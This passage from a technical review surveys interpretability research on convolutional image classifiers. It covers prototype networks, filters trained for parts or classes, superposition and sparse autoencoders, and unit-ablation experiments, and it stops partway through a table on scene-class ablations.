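*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) describes how PIP-Net's training begins without class labels. One loss term encourages two altered copies of the same patch to activate the same prototype, and another encourages every prototype to appear at least once in each batch of images. A second stage adds the classification error and favours a small number of prototypes per class. An occurrence distribution computed between the two stages would measure selectivity that emerged without class labels in this training, much as clustering all classes together does, whereas one computed after the second stage would also reflect the labels.

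Schlinge and colleagues compare PIP-Net with ProtoPNet and ProtoPool on 22 measures, including one called entropy, which is meant to measure how well a prototype discriminates between classes. But they compute it without class labels, from a ten-bin histogram of the prototype's scores over all test images, so it shows whether the prototype responds selectively to images, not whether it responds selectively to classes. Suppose one prototype responds fully to the 29 test photographs of one species, and another responds just as strongly to 29 photographs of 29 different species. If neither responds to anything else, they have identical histograms and therefore the same entropy score, although the class labels of the photographs they respond to have entropies of 0 and 4.86 bits.

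### Filters trained for one part or one class

Other methods train ordinary filters to be selective, without prototypes. In 2018, Quanshi Zhang, Ying Nian Wu and Song-Chun Zhu presented an interpretable CNN, which adds a loss to a high convolutional layer so that each filter represents one object part. In 2020, Liang and colleagues trained filters that each represent one class. Selectivity for parts can conflict with selectivity for classes, since many parts occur in several classes.

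In *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) object that the 2018 filters can only represent parts in "ball-like areas", and that class-specific filters do not represent parts at all. Their method divides a layer's filters into groups and trains each group to respond to one part or region. The similarity of two filters is the correlation between their feature maps over many images, plus 1. The training loss is lower when the total similarity among the filters in each group is high relative to their total similarity to all filters in the layer. Training alternates between adjusting the network and regrouping the filters.

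For networks with several classes, a second loss favours groups of filters that respond to very few of them. It describes each image by the mean response of every group and rewards a high ratio of similarity between images of the same class to their similarity to all images. Suppose there are two groups and equal numbers of cat and dog images. If one group responds only to cats and the other only to dogs, the ratio is 1 for each class and the loss is −2. If both groups respond equally to everything, each ratio is 0.5 and the loss is −1. The loss therefore favours low label entropy, even when the part is a leg that both animals have.

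Shen and colleagues test the filters by measuring entropy over parts instead of classes. They calculate the share of a filter's active pixels that falls on each part, then compute the entropy of these shares. For birds, the parts are the head, torso, legs, tail and background. A filter that responds only to heads has an entropy of 0, whatever the species.

For networks with several classes, they change the categories to the whole object and the background of each class. PASCAL-Part has six kinds of animal, which makes twelve categories. A filter that responded equally to heads in all six animals would have an entropy of 2.58 bits out of a possible 3.58, so this version penalises a perfect head detector for responding to more than one class.

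The filters that Shen and colleagues trained were more consistent than ordinary filters, which were hardly more consistent than feature maps shuffled between images. This result is compatible with the evidence that some AlexNet units detect wheels and heads, because it is an average over all filters, and a few good part detectors would barely change it. The comparison also fixes how much of the image the filters cover. At high coverage, the threshold must be low enough to include weak responses, which tend to be less specific than a unit's strongest ones.

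### A prior on how often a part occurs

*Interpretable and Accurate Fine-grained Recognition via Region Grouping* (Huang and Li, 2020) builds in an assumption about images instead of classes. The network learns one vector for each of a few parts (five for birds) and divides each position in the feature map among the parts according to how close its features are to each vector. A part's occurrence in an image is the highest value in its assignment map after slight smoothing, from 0 (absent) to 1 (clearly present).

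The method assumes that a part's occurrence values form a U-shaped distribution over images, with most values near 0 or 1. A bird's legs, for example, are either visible or hidden, so something with intermediate values in every image is probably not a part. During training, the network sorts a part's occurrence values over a batch of images and compares them with the values that the assumed distribution would produce. The average gap, measured on a logarithmic scale, serves as a training loss.

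A U-shaped distribution over images does not imply a peaked distribution over classes. Suppose a dataset has twelve equally common classes, and a part is clearly present in one twelfth of the images and absent from the rest. The label entropy of the images with the part is 0 if they all belong to one class and 3.58 bits if they are spread evenly over all twelve, but the distribution over images is the same U shape in both cases.

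Huang and Li's settings work against class selectivity. For birds, they put nearly all the weight near 1, so every part should occur in nearly every photograph and hence in every species. For iNaturalist, a collection of 5,089 species of animals and plants, their distribution has a mean of two thirds, so a part should occur on average in two thirds of the images, more than any single species could supply. The model distinguishes classes by the appearance of each region, such as the colour of the head, because nearly every bird has a head.

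The assumption improves the parts. Huang and Li used the centres of the part maps to predict the positions of the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth in photographs of faces. The average error was 8.4% of the distance between the eyes with the U-shaped cost and 12.3% without it. A linear regression combined all the part maps to make these predictions, so the result does not show that any one map corresponds to one feature. Accuracy at recognising facial attributes was almost the same, at 91.5% with the cost and 91.3% without it. Classification accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a network's parts are meaningful.

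The method often failed on iNaturalist. Huang and Li suspect that one distribution cannot describe parts as different as leaves and legs.

### Whether a prototype keeps its meaning

A prototype that explains anything has to match the same kind of thing from one image to the next. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, reviewed 53 papers on part-prototype networks and found no agreed way to test this. The existing tests ask different things:

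| Test | What changes | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Part purity (Nauta and colleagues) | the image | the labelled part that the prototype's patches overlap |
| Consistency (Huang and colleagues, 2023) | the image | the labelled part on which the prototype focuses |
| Noise and compression (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2021) | small details of one image | the prototype's match |
| Spatial misalignment (Sacha and colleagues) | the area outside the highlighted patch | the strength and place of the match |

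Part purity is the fraction of a prototype's patches that overlap the same labelled part. Unlike the class purity used for units, it does not fall when different vehicle classes share a wheel prototype. But overlapping a part is much easier than matching its outline. If every patch is large enough to include a bird's beak, eye and throat, the prototype has a part purity of 1 for each of them, and the score can't show which one the prototype responds to.

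Nauta and colleagues tried to make prototypes purer by using a training loss for altered copies of a patch, but this has not solved the problem. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users of PIP-Net often meet prototypes that mix several concepts, and proposes a method for splitting these into separate prototypes. This mixing resembles the problem of polysemantic units, and it occurs in the same kind of network even when training explicitly aims at consistency.

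Hoffmann and colleagues found that ProtoPNet handles compression artefacts and adversarial examples (images altered slightly to mislead a network) poorly, though they did not conclude that prototypes are worthless. In a test that builds on theirs, Schlinge and colleagues raise brightness, contrast and saturation by 12.5%, shift the hue, blur the image slightly, add 5% noise and save it as a JPEG at 90% quality. They then measure how far a prototype's best match moves and the percentage change in its score, so a fall from 4 to 3 is a 25% change. Because all the alterations are applied together, a poor result cannot be attributed to any one of them.

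Huang and colleagues' 2023 paper introduced a stability score as well as the consistency score, and a new network designed to improve both. The network aligns its deep feature maps with positions in the image and enforces class-specific prototypes. Enforcing them builds in even more selectivity, so a more consistent prototype in this network is no better as evidence of how classes and parts relate in ordinary networks.

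The similarity a network computes can also differ from the similarity people see. Kim and colleagues studied this mismatch in ProtoTree, a network that classifies images through a series of yes-or-no comparisons with prototypes. In an example that Elhadri and colleagues reproduce, the network gives similarities of 0.960 to 0.993 to patches and prototypes that may look quite different to a person. A high score does not show whether the match depends on colour, shape or texture. One network, LucidPPN, addresses this by learning colour separately from shape and texture.

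A prototype can be perfectly consistent and still represent something other than the object. Elhadri and colleagues describe a PIP-Net trained on photographs of skin lesions in which coloured patches appeared only beside benign lesions. The network learned prototypes for these patches. Such a prototype could have high class purity and always match the same thing, even though the patches have nothing to do with the skin.

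Training the same network design twice can produce different prototypes. A name given to a prototype therefore applies only to the trained network it came from, and researchers need several training runs to show that a part matters for a class in general.

### Whether the highlighted patch caused the match

ProtoPNet marks a rectangle on the photograph as the region that looks like the prototype. To find the rectangle, it enlarges the 7 by 7 map of similarities to the size of the image and encloses the top 5% of values. Each position in the map lines up with a 32 by 32 pixel square, but its receptive field is much larger, so the match may depend on pixels far outside the rectangle.

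The benchmark by Sacha and colleagues tests this by altering the image outside the highlighted rectangle. If the rectangle is right, the prototype's score should hardly change. Schlinge and colleagues use a version with mild random noise and measure the rectangle's shift as 1 minus the intersection over union of its old and new positions. If a rectangle moves sideways by half its width, the overlap is a third of the combined area and the shift is 0.67.

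Sacha and colleagues address this problem by adding a term to the training loss. The term penalizes differences between the region highlighted in the full image and the region highlighted when everything except the prototype's part is masked. Schlinge and colleagues instead replace the enlarged map with a method that traces the similarity score back through the layers to the pixels. This shows more accurately what the network used, but it does not make the network use a smaller region.

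*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) claims that its network, PixPNet, is the only one that truly localises to object parts. One of its tests starts from a random image and restores the real pixels one at a time, starting with those the explanation ranks highest. If the ranking is right, the prototype's similarity score should recover early. The test is sensible, but the claim of being the only such method comes from PixPNet's designers.

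These problems affect counts of part detectors as well as explanations of decisions. If a prototype's rectangle covers a wing but its score depends on the whole bird, a test based on the rectangle will count the prototype as a wing detector when it is closer to a species detector.

### Accuracy under enforced selectivity

What the trained models do establish is how accurate a classifier can be when its evidence has to come from class-specific patches. Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary versions of the same networks on bird photographs cropped to the bird:

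| Network | With ten prototypes per class | Ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

Adding prototypes lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, and it raised accuracy for the two VGG networks. The prototype versions also have extra layers and a different training procedure, so these differences do not isolate the effect of selectivity. Cropping the photographs also improves accuracy. On whole photographs, the prototype versions of VGG-19 and the two DenseNets reached only 72.7% to 75.7%.

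*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* also reports that the published code for ProtoPNet and the extensions the paper discusses uses no validation set, a separate set of images for choosing settings. If researchers choose settings by their results on the test images, the reported accuracy will be somewhat too high.

Rymarczyk and colleagues' experiments come closest to varying the degree of selectivity while holding the number of prototypes fixed:

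| Network and number of prototypes | One class per prototype | Merged after training | Every prototype open to every class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, 400 | 72.6% | 74.7% | 68.3% |
| ResNet-152, 1,000 | 71.5% | 73.6% | 69.4% |
| DenseNet-121, 1,000 | 46.2% | 74.7% | 37.6% |
| DenseNet-161, 600 | 70.8% | 76.5% | 68.2% |

Partial sharing is the most accurate in every row. This fits the idea that some parts belong to one species and others to several, but the merged models had the advantage of starting with 2,000 prototypes and training for longer before merging. The models in the last column also lacked the loss terms that organise prototypes by class. The DenseNet-121 result of 46.2% looks like a training failure, since the same network reached 80.2% with ten prototypes per class and still had five per class here.

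Training filters to stand for parts or classes has a similarly small effect on accuracy. On PASCAL's six animal classes, Shen and colleagues' method lowered the accuracy of a VGG-16 from 89.7% to 87.5% and raised that of a DenseNet-121 from 91.3% to 91.8%. They did not try it on many classes because each class would get very few filters. A layer with 512 filters has only about one for every two ImageNet classes, so it would need more units to give each class its own, as ProtoPNet does for 200 bird species.

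## Single units compared with combinations of units

AlexNet's conv5 has 256 units, too few to have one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, let alone one for each part of each object. But a layer can represent more things than it has units by using combinations of units. If it does, tests of single units would miss much of the information in the layer.

### Concepts as directions

A direction in a layer's feature space is a list of weights, one for each unit, and an image patch's response along that direction is the weighted sum of the units' responses to the patch. A single unit is the special case where one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) propose that the basic elements of a network are directions that respond to something specific. They find that these directions are often single units but sometimes combinations of units, and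 they call the proposal speculative.

If concepts are directions, weak selectivity in single units proves little. The argument has four steps:

1. The next layer computes weighted sums of this layer's outputs, so it can read any direction as easily as a single unit.
2. A concept is therefore available to the next layer if some direction responds to it and to little else.
3. Training changes the weights only to improve the network's output, which does not require that direction to coincide with a unit.
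4. So a layer can represent wheels well even if none of its units is selective for wheels.

Suppose unit A responds with 1 to both wheels and fur, and unit B responds with 1 to fur alone. Neither unit responds only to wheels, but A − B is 1 for wheels and 0 for fur.

The step about training is doubtful because the rectifier acts on each unit separately after the weighted sum. Mixing the units before the rectifier would change the network's output, so the units are not an arbitrary choice of axes, and training might favour aligning concepts with them.

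A network could represent a concept even if its individual units track it only weakly, but that does not show that the network does represent it. Even if a researcher finds a direction that tracks wheels, the later layers may not use it.

### The rotation test

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that random combinations of units in the higher layers were as interpretable as the units themselves. If so, names such as "wheel unit" would be arbitrary, since almost any combination of units could be given a name. Bau and colleagues used network dissection to test whether most combinations of units match interpretable concepts or whether training aligns concepts with single units. Replacing the units with combinations of them should reduce the number of concepts that dissection finds only if the second hypothesis is true.

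They used the 256 conv5 units of an AlexNet trained on Places and mixed them with a random rotation. A rotation replaces the units with the same number of new ones, each a weighted sum of the old ones, and keeps all lengths and angles in feature space. With only two units, a rotation by 45 degrees gives

A′ = (A + B)/√2 and B′ = (B − A)/√2

If unit A responds with 1 to wheels and 0 to dogs, and unit B does the reverse, the combination A′ = (A + B)/√2 responds with 0.71 to both. The combination B′ = (B − A)/√2 still responds most strongly to dogs, so neither new unit responds most strongly to wheels alone. No information is lost, because a later layer can recover A as (A′ − B′)/√2 and B as (A′ + B′)/√2.

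After the full rotation of conv5, 80% fewer labels had a matching unit. Smaller rotations had smaller effects. This is strong evidence that individual units match labels better than arbitrary directions do.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on a later version of Places and one on ImageNet. The number of matches fell in both. They also checked that the rotated features were just as useful by freezing the network up to pool5 and retraining the fully connected layers. This raised scene accuracy from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original features and to 51.7% with the rotated ones. The number of concepts that match single units is therefore a poor guide to how well a network can classify.

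One of their examples suggests that Szegedy and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion because a random combination of units can look as meaningful as a single unit when judged only by the images that activate it most. In the rotated network, the images that most activated one random combination consistently showed heads, but over the whole dataset that combination overlapped less with labelled heads than the best original unit did.

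However, this test is easy for units to pass. The squares of a direction's 256 weights must add up to 1, so a typical weight in a random direction is about 1/16, and the direction combines small contributions from nearly every unit. Units clearly match concepts better than these random mixtures do, but the test does not compare them with combinations chosen to match a concept.

Single units may also stand out less from combinations of units in some networks than in others. Adding batch normalisation, a step that rescales each unit's responses separately during training, substantially lowered AlexNet's number of matches, while its accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues guess that batch normalisation lets the network rotate its axes more easily as it learns. They did not test this, and batch normalisation does not itself mix units.

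### Learned combinations against the best filter

For each concept in Broden, Fong and Vedaldi (*Net2Vec*, 2018) trained a weighted combination of all the filters in a layer and compared it with the layer's best single filter. The rotation test does not include this comparison. Most of their results are for an AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

There were two tasks. In segmentation, the combination had to mark the pixels that show the concept, for 682 concepts with pixel labels. Each filter k counts as active at a position if its response Aₖ exceeds Tₖ, the same threshold as in network dissection. The combination marks a position if

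Σ wₖ × [Aₖ > Tₖ] > 0

where the bracket is 1 for an active filter and 0 otherwise. If three filters have weights of 2, 1 and −1.5, a position where only the last two are active gets −0.5 and stays unmarked. In classification, the combination used each filter's average response over the whole image to decide whether the image contained the concept, for 1,189 concepts.

Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights and chose the best filter on training images, then scored both on validation images. The combination did at least as well as the best filter for these shares of concepts:

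| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Most of the exceptions are concepts that are very small or have few training images. For instance, 103 of the 133 classification failures in conv5 were concepts with at most 20 training images. These failures probably reflect a shortage of labels more than an advantage of single filters.

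The number of filters needed depended on the kind of concept. Segmentation in conv5 was best with 8 filters for parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours, while classification performance levelled off at about 50 filters for most categories. The segmentation numbers are approximate because Fong and Vedaldi doubled the number of filters at each step, up to 128. Scores for parts fell with more than 8 filters, which they attribute to unstable training on small regions. Other filters may therefore carry information about parts that this training could not use. These results agree with the findings that groups of about 19 units detect parts better than single units and that most PASCAL classes need dozens of filters. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses a 16-filter version of Net2Vec as one of its baselines.

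Part of the combinations' advantage in segmentation comes from how the test works. A single filter can mark only the positions where its activation exceeds a fixed threshold, which may be too few to cover a large object. A combination with positive weights can cover more because it marks every position where any of its filters is active. The score also includes only images that contain the concept, so false alarms in other images don't lower it for either method. Combinations also did better in classification, which is a cleaner comparison because it has no such threshold and uses images with and without the concept.

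Combining filters raised segmentation scores five- to sixfold in networks trained without human labels, compared with two- to fourfold in networks trained on ImageNet or Places. Fong and Vedaldi conclude that the networks trained without labels spread Broden's concepts over more filters. This fits the small number of object detectors that dissection found in those networks, and it illustrates that a network can contain information about a concept even when no single unit matches it.

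For 82% of the concepts in conv5, filters that segment the concept well on their own also tend to have larger positive weights in the combination. The best single filter for a concept is often part of how the layer represents it, but not all of it.

### Whether combinations separate parts from classes

Fong and Vedaldi measured the similarity of two concepts by the cosine between their weight vectors. In the segmentation task, the concept closest to "wheel" is "bicycle", at 0.86, followed by "motorbike" at 0.66. Combining units therefore doesn't automatically separate a part from the class it belongs to. Wheels make up much of a bicycle, so the two labels share many pixels, and training only on images that contain the concept does little to stop the wheel combination from responding to the rest of the bicycle.

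In the classification task, the nearest concepts to "wheel" are "headlight" (0.66) and "car" (0.53). An image with a wheel usually contains a vehicle, so a combination of units can do well on "wheel" by recognising vehicles in general. Both the direction a researcher finds and the name a unit receives depend on the labels and the task.

Fong and Vedaldi also add and subtract these vectors, as in word analogies. "Grass" plus "blue" minus "green" comes closest to "sky", with a cosine of 0.17. Chance alone would typically produce a cosine at least this high, since the closest of 682 random vectors with 256 entries to any given vector would typically have a cosine of about 0.2.

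### Units that respond to unrelated things

A unit can be a poor detector of one concept because it also responds to others. In *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’*, Fong and Vedaldi list 13 conv5 filters that each segment more than one concept with an intersection over union above 0.15. Many of these combinations are easy to explain. Filter 66 matches horses, sheep and cows, and seems to respond to the torsos of farm animals. Filter 248 matches bicycles, steering wheels, labyrinths and paisley, and appears to respond to round, swirling patterns. Each of these filters may respond to a single thing that has no label.

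Olah and colleagues describe a unit that is harder to explain in this way. Unit 55 in mixed4e, a layer in the later half of GoogLeNet (which they call InceptionV1), responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The images they generated for it by activation maximisation showed the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts. If the unit responded to a pattern that all three share, the images should have converged on that pattern. That they showed separate features is good evidence that the unit is polysemantic, but this is only one unit, and Olah and colleagues do not count how many others are like it. Mu and Andreas's figure of 31% is for a different network and depends on their own judgement of which concepts are related.

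Polysemantic units make it hard to trace how a network works. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

### The car unit

Olah and colleagues also found a unit in mixed4c, two layers earlier, that responds to cars. They worked out from the weights connecting it to units in the previous layer that it is excited by windows at the top of its filter's area and wheels at the bottom. The unit thus tracks a class by combining parts in a particular arrangement. The weights are stronger evidence of this than a list of car photographs because they show how the network computes the response.

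The next layer has no equivalent car unit. Instead, the car unit feeds into several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues use the term "superposition" for when a network spreads a feature over units that are mostly used for something else, presumably to save units for more important features.

A small example shows how this could work without losing information. Suppose unit A responds with 1 to terriers, unit B responds with 1 to poodles, and both respond with 0.8 to cars. The next layer can separate all three using weighted sums followed by a rectifier:

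| Patch shows | A | B | Terrier: A − B | Poodle: B − A | Car: A + B − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Poodle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Terrier and poodle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two units can represent three features as long as no two of the features appear in the same patch. In the last row, two do appear together, and the units respond to a terrier beside a poodle as they would to a car. The scheme saves the most units when features are rare and seldom occur together. Large layers can represent many more features this way, because a space with n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

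*Zoom In* reports the connections from the car unit to the dog units, but their purpose is conjecture. The paper does not measure how accurately later layers recover cars from the mixture. A polysemantic unit does not prove superposition, and the forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues for keeping the two ideas separate. In the rotation test, rotating two pure units creates a mixed one, but the layer still has as many units as features, so it can represent them all without superposition.

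### How strongest patches hide or reveal a mixture

In the example, unit A's strongest patches would all show terriers, because cars excite it slightly less. Suppose its response is between 0.9 and 1 for 60 photographs of terriers, between 0.7 and 0.8 for 90 photographs of cars, and lower for everything else. The 50 strongest images are all terriers, which gives a purity of 1 and an entropy of 0. The 150 strongest are 40% terriers and 60% cars, with an entropy of 0.97 bits. The same unit therefore appears perfectly selective for terriers or mostly responsive to cars, depending on how many images are counted.

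In AlexNet, filter 96 is the best single conv5 filter for segmenting trains, but the first photograph of a train ranks only 27th among the images that activate it most. Someone who looked at only the top 20 images would not connect the filter with trains. For the learned combination of filters, most of the top images show trains or similar objects, such as buses.

When a unit responds about equally to several different things, a short list of patches is enough to reveal them, but counting by class may still not show what is mixed. If the GoogLeNet unit's responses were divided equally among cat faces, cat legs and car fronts, a count with broad classes would give 67% cats and 33% cars, an entropy of 0.92 bits. A wheel unit that responded twice as often to cars as to buses would have the same entropy, even though it detects a single part. Distinguishing the two units requires looking at the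 patches or using part labels.

Fong and Vedaldi suggest showing images from across the range of segmentation scores instead of only the highest-scoring ones. They ranked the images of a concept by how well a single filter or a combination of filters segmented the concept, and took one example from each tenth of the range above zero. For dogs and airplanes, the combinations marked sensible regions even in most of the low-scoring examples, while the single filters did so only in the high-scoring ones. The single filters also scored zero on many images, often because none of their responses exceeded the threshold.

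### Sparse autoencoders

Net2Vec finds directions only for concepts that someone has labelled. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without labels. It takes a feature vector x from one layer and computes a larger set of new features, each from a weighted sum of the units:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

It then tries to rebuild the original vector from them:

x ≈ Σ fᵢ × dᵢ

Training adjusts the weights eᵢ, the offsets bᵢ and the directions dᵢ to make the reconstruction accurate while keeping most of the features at zero. A k-sparse autoencoder keeps only the k largest features for each input and sets the rest to zero. The patch prototypes from k-means are an extreme version of the same idea, since k-means assigns each patch to exactly one prototype. An autoencoder can instead represent a patch as a combination of features, such as a wheel plus a shiny surface.

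If a layer holds features in superposition, the autoencoder should separate them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) tested this in GoogLeNet's early layers, which contain families of units that each respond to curves at a different angle. Some angles had no unit, and the autoencoder found features for curves at such angles. It also split some polysemantic units into features with a more consistent meaning. This supports the view that a layer can represent something without having a unit for it, although curves are neither classes nor semantic parts.

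*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continued this work on the same network. GoogLeNet's layers consist of parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and the paper examines how features specialise by branch. It also shows examples of features in superposition across more than one layer. It leaves automated interpretation of the features to later work, so it does not systematically count what they respond to.

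Much of the other work on images concerns transformers. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to CLIP and DINOv2, and Lim and colleagues measured the label entropies on a CLIP transformer. For convolutional classifiers, there seems to be no published comparison of how class-specific or part-specific an autoencoder's features and the layer's own units are.

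A fair comparison of single units with autoencoder features would match them by how often they fire and report precision and hit rate for both. Training an autoencoder favours features that are usually off, which tends to raise precision and lower the hit rate. A large autoencoder might also split "car wheel" into separate features for wheels seen from the side and wheels seen at an angle, with the same effect.

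### Selective and mixed units in larger models

The 2026 study by Dravid and colleagues suggests that some features may be best found in single units and others in combinations of units. They looked for "Rosetta neurons", units that recur in separately trained models. To find them, they ran the same images through two models, correlated every unit in one with every unit in the other, and kept the pairs in which each unit was the other's best match.

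The number of Rosetta neurons grew as a power of the total number of units, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. At an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of all units falls by 60%. Untrained models had few matches and no such trend.

Dravid and colleagues explain this as competition for limited space. They rank features by importance, assume that importance falls as 1/r^β with rank r, and calculate how cleanly a network should isolate each feature in a single unit. The best allocation is

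s(r) = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for ranks up to r₀, and 0 beyond

Here the score s compares the feature's signal in its best unit with interference from other features. If β is 2 and r₀ is 100, the tenth most important feature scores 99 and the fiftieth scores 3, while all features past the hundredth stay mixed. With four times as many units, r₀ doubles to roughly 200, and the same two features score 399 and 15. Quadrupling the number of units therefore doubles the number of features that score at least 3, from 50 to 100.

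The exponent only weakly supports this theory, because β is not measured separately and can be chosen to fit. The theory also predicts that as models grow, shared units, called Rosetta neurons, should respond more consistently to one theme, while other units should still respond to a mixture. To test this in vision models, Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4, a language model that also takes images, the 20 images that most strongly activated each sampled unit and asked whether they had a single coherent theme. As model size increased, the proportion of units with one theme rose among Rosetta neurons and fell among the others.

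Twenty images can easily fail to reveal that a unit responds to a mixture of features, as with filter 96. The matching procedure probably also favours units that don't mix features, since a unit with its own particular mixture is less likely to have a counterpart in another model. This could explain why Rosetta neurons are more selective at any given model size. It does not obviously explain why the gap widens as models grow, although larger models have a smaller share of matched units, and those may be more exceptional.

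All the models in the study are transformers, including the vision models and the image generators used for matching. The closest evidence from a convolutional network comes from Bau and colleagues, who widened AlexNet and found that the number of matched labels eventually grew more slowly than the number of units. But the network may simply have run out of Broden labels to match, or of concepts useful for recognising scenes.

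## What happens when class-selective units are removed or suppressed

Three claims about a class-selective unit are easy to confuse, and each needs a different experiment:

| Claim | Experiment |
|---|---|
| The unit's responses go with the class | Record its responses to labelled images |
| The trained network needs the unit for that class | Switch the unit off and measure accuracy on the class |
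| Networks need class-selective units to classify well | Train networks under a penalty on class selectivity and measure their accuracy |

Switching a unit off, or ablation, cannot settle the last claim. As Leavitt and Morcos point out, it only shows the effect of removing a unit from a network that was trained with it. The penalty experiment shows whether a network can work without selective units, but not whether an ordinary network relies on the ones it has.

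### Removing units and comparing their selectivity

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ablated units in three networks: a small fully connected network for the handwritten digits of MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They ablated each convolutional unit by holding its whole feature map at zero. They then compared each unit's class selectivity index with how much its removal changed the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, over test images.

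A unit's selectivity hardly predicted its importance. The rank correlation between selectivity and importance was only 0.095 in the digit network. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, with no relationship in the later ones. In ResNet-50, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing others. Morcos and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the selectivity index with mutual information, which is also high for units that carry information about many classes.

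Morcos and colleagues found other signs that good networks depend little on single units. They trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, and the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Batch normalisation made networks more robust to ablation and their units less class-selective. They concluded that highly selective units may even be harmful, and that explanations of a network based on such units may mislead. They did not test whether this conclusion extends to units selective for other features, such as parts.

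However, selective units look unimportant when ablation is measured by overall accuracy. Setting a unit to zero changes nothing on images where its output was already zero, so removing a unit that responds only to cats can affect only the cat images, which are a tenth of CIFAR-10. An unselective unit responds to many more images, and removing it can do harm on all of them. Even if the network relied equally on both units whenever they responded, removing the unselective one would have a larger average effect. If removing a unit made the network misclassify every image of one ImageNet class but affected none of the other 999, overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points.

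### Losses that an average hides

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment but measured the loss of accuracy for each class separately. They used AlexNet and ResNet-18, each trained on ImageNet and on the 365-category version of Places.

Unit 115 in conv5 of the AlexNet trained on Places responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also reduced it on fountains and hot springs. In the ImageNet network, a unit that responds to wheels mattered most for classes in which wheels are an important part. Removing any single conv5 unit from the Places network lowered overall accuracy by less than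 1 point, but for more than half of the units, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

The largest accuracy loss among hundreds of classes overstates a unit's importance, because some classes will lose accuracy by chance. Suppose removing a unit randomly changed 2% of the network's answers from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right. On Places, with 365 classes and 200 test images per class, the largest loss would typically be about 4 percentage points, while on ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 50 images per class, it would be about 10. A loss of 10 points is therefore more convincing on Places than on ImageNet. The losses of 23 and 50 points are far too large to be explained by this kind of chance, and the affected classes are the ones a person would expect from looking at the images that activate the unit most strongly.

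To address this problem, Zhou and colleagues also ran a control in which they rotated a layer's features at random, set one rotated coordinate to zero, rotated the features back and measured the accuracy losses again. Removing a random direction in this way reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class less than removing a real unit did, both in AlexNet's conv5 and in the last stage of ResNet-18. The two kinds of removal differed much less in their effect on overall accuracy. The dependence of particular classes on particular units is therefore specific to the units and would not appear for just any direction in the layer.

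In the AlexNet trained on Places, the more selective a conv5 unit was, the less its removal reduced overall accuracy and the more it reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class. The first finding agrees with Morcos and colleagues' result, and the second explains why that result need not mean that selective units do nothing. The sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights predicted both the overall loss of accuracy and the loss on the worst-hit class.

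Removing a unit does not always reduce accuracy most for the class the unit prefers. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which class would be hit hardest from the unit's selectivity for all 365 classes, using units from three AlexNets, and tested it on units from two others. It was right for only 38% of the units, but a random guess would be right less than 1% of the time, so selectivity does help predict the class. Predictions from the unit's overlap with labelled concepts did about as well, at 39%.

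*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly reports that some units mattered for most classes, some only for specific classes, and some not at all.

### Twenty units for each scene

Removing several units together reduces accuracy much more than removing one. Zhou and colleagues removed conv5 units from AlexNet one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Accuracy on that class fell by about 28 percentage points on average after five units were removed, and by more than 40 after ten. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

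In 2020, Bau and colleagues ran a stricter version of this experiment on the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 for scenes, the network with the airplane unit. For each of the 365 scene classes, they ranked the layer's 512 units by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on that class in the training images. They then removed the top units together and measured accuracy on validation images, so that the units were not chosen and tested on the same images. They measured balanced accuracy at telling the class from all others, for which guessing gives 50%.

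For ski resorts, the four most important units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees:

| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
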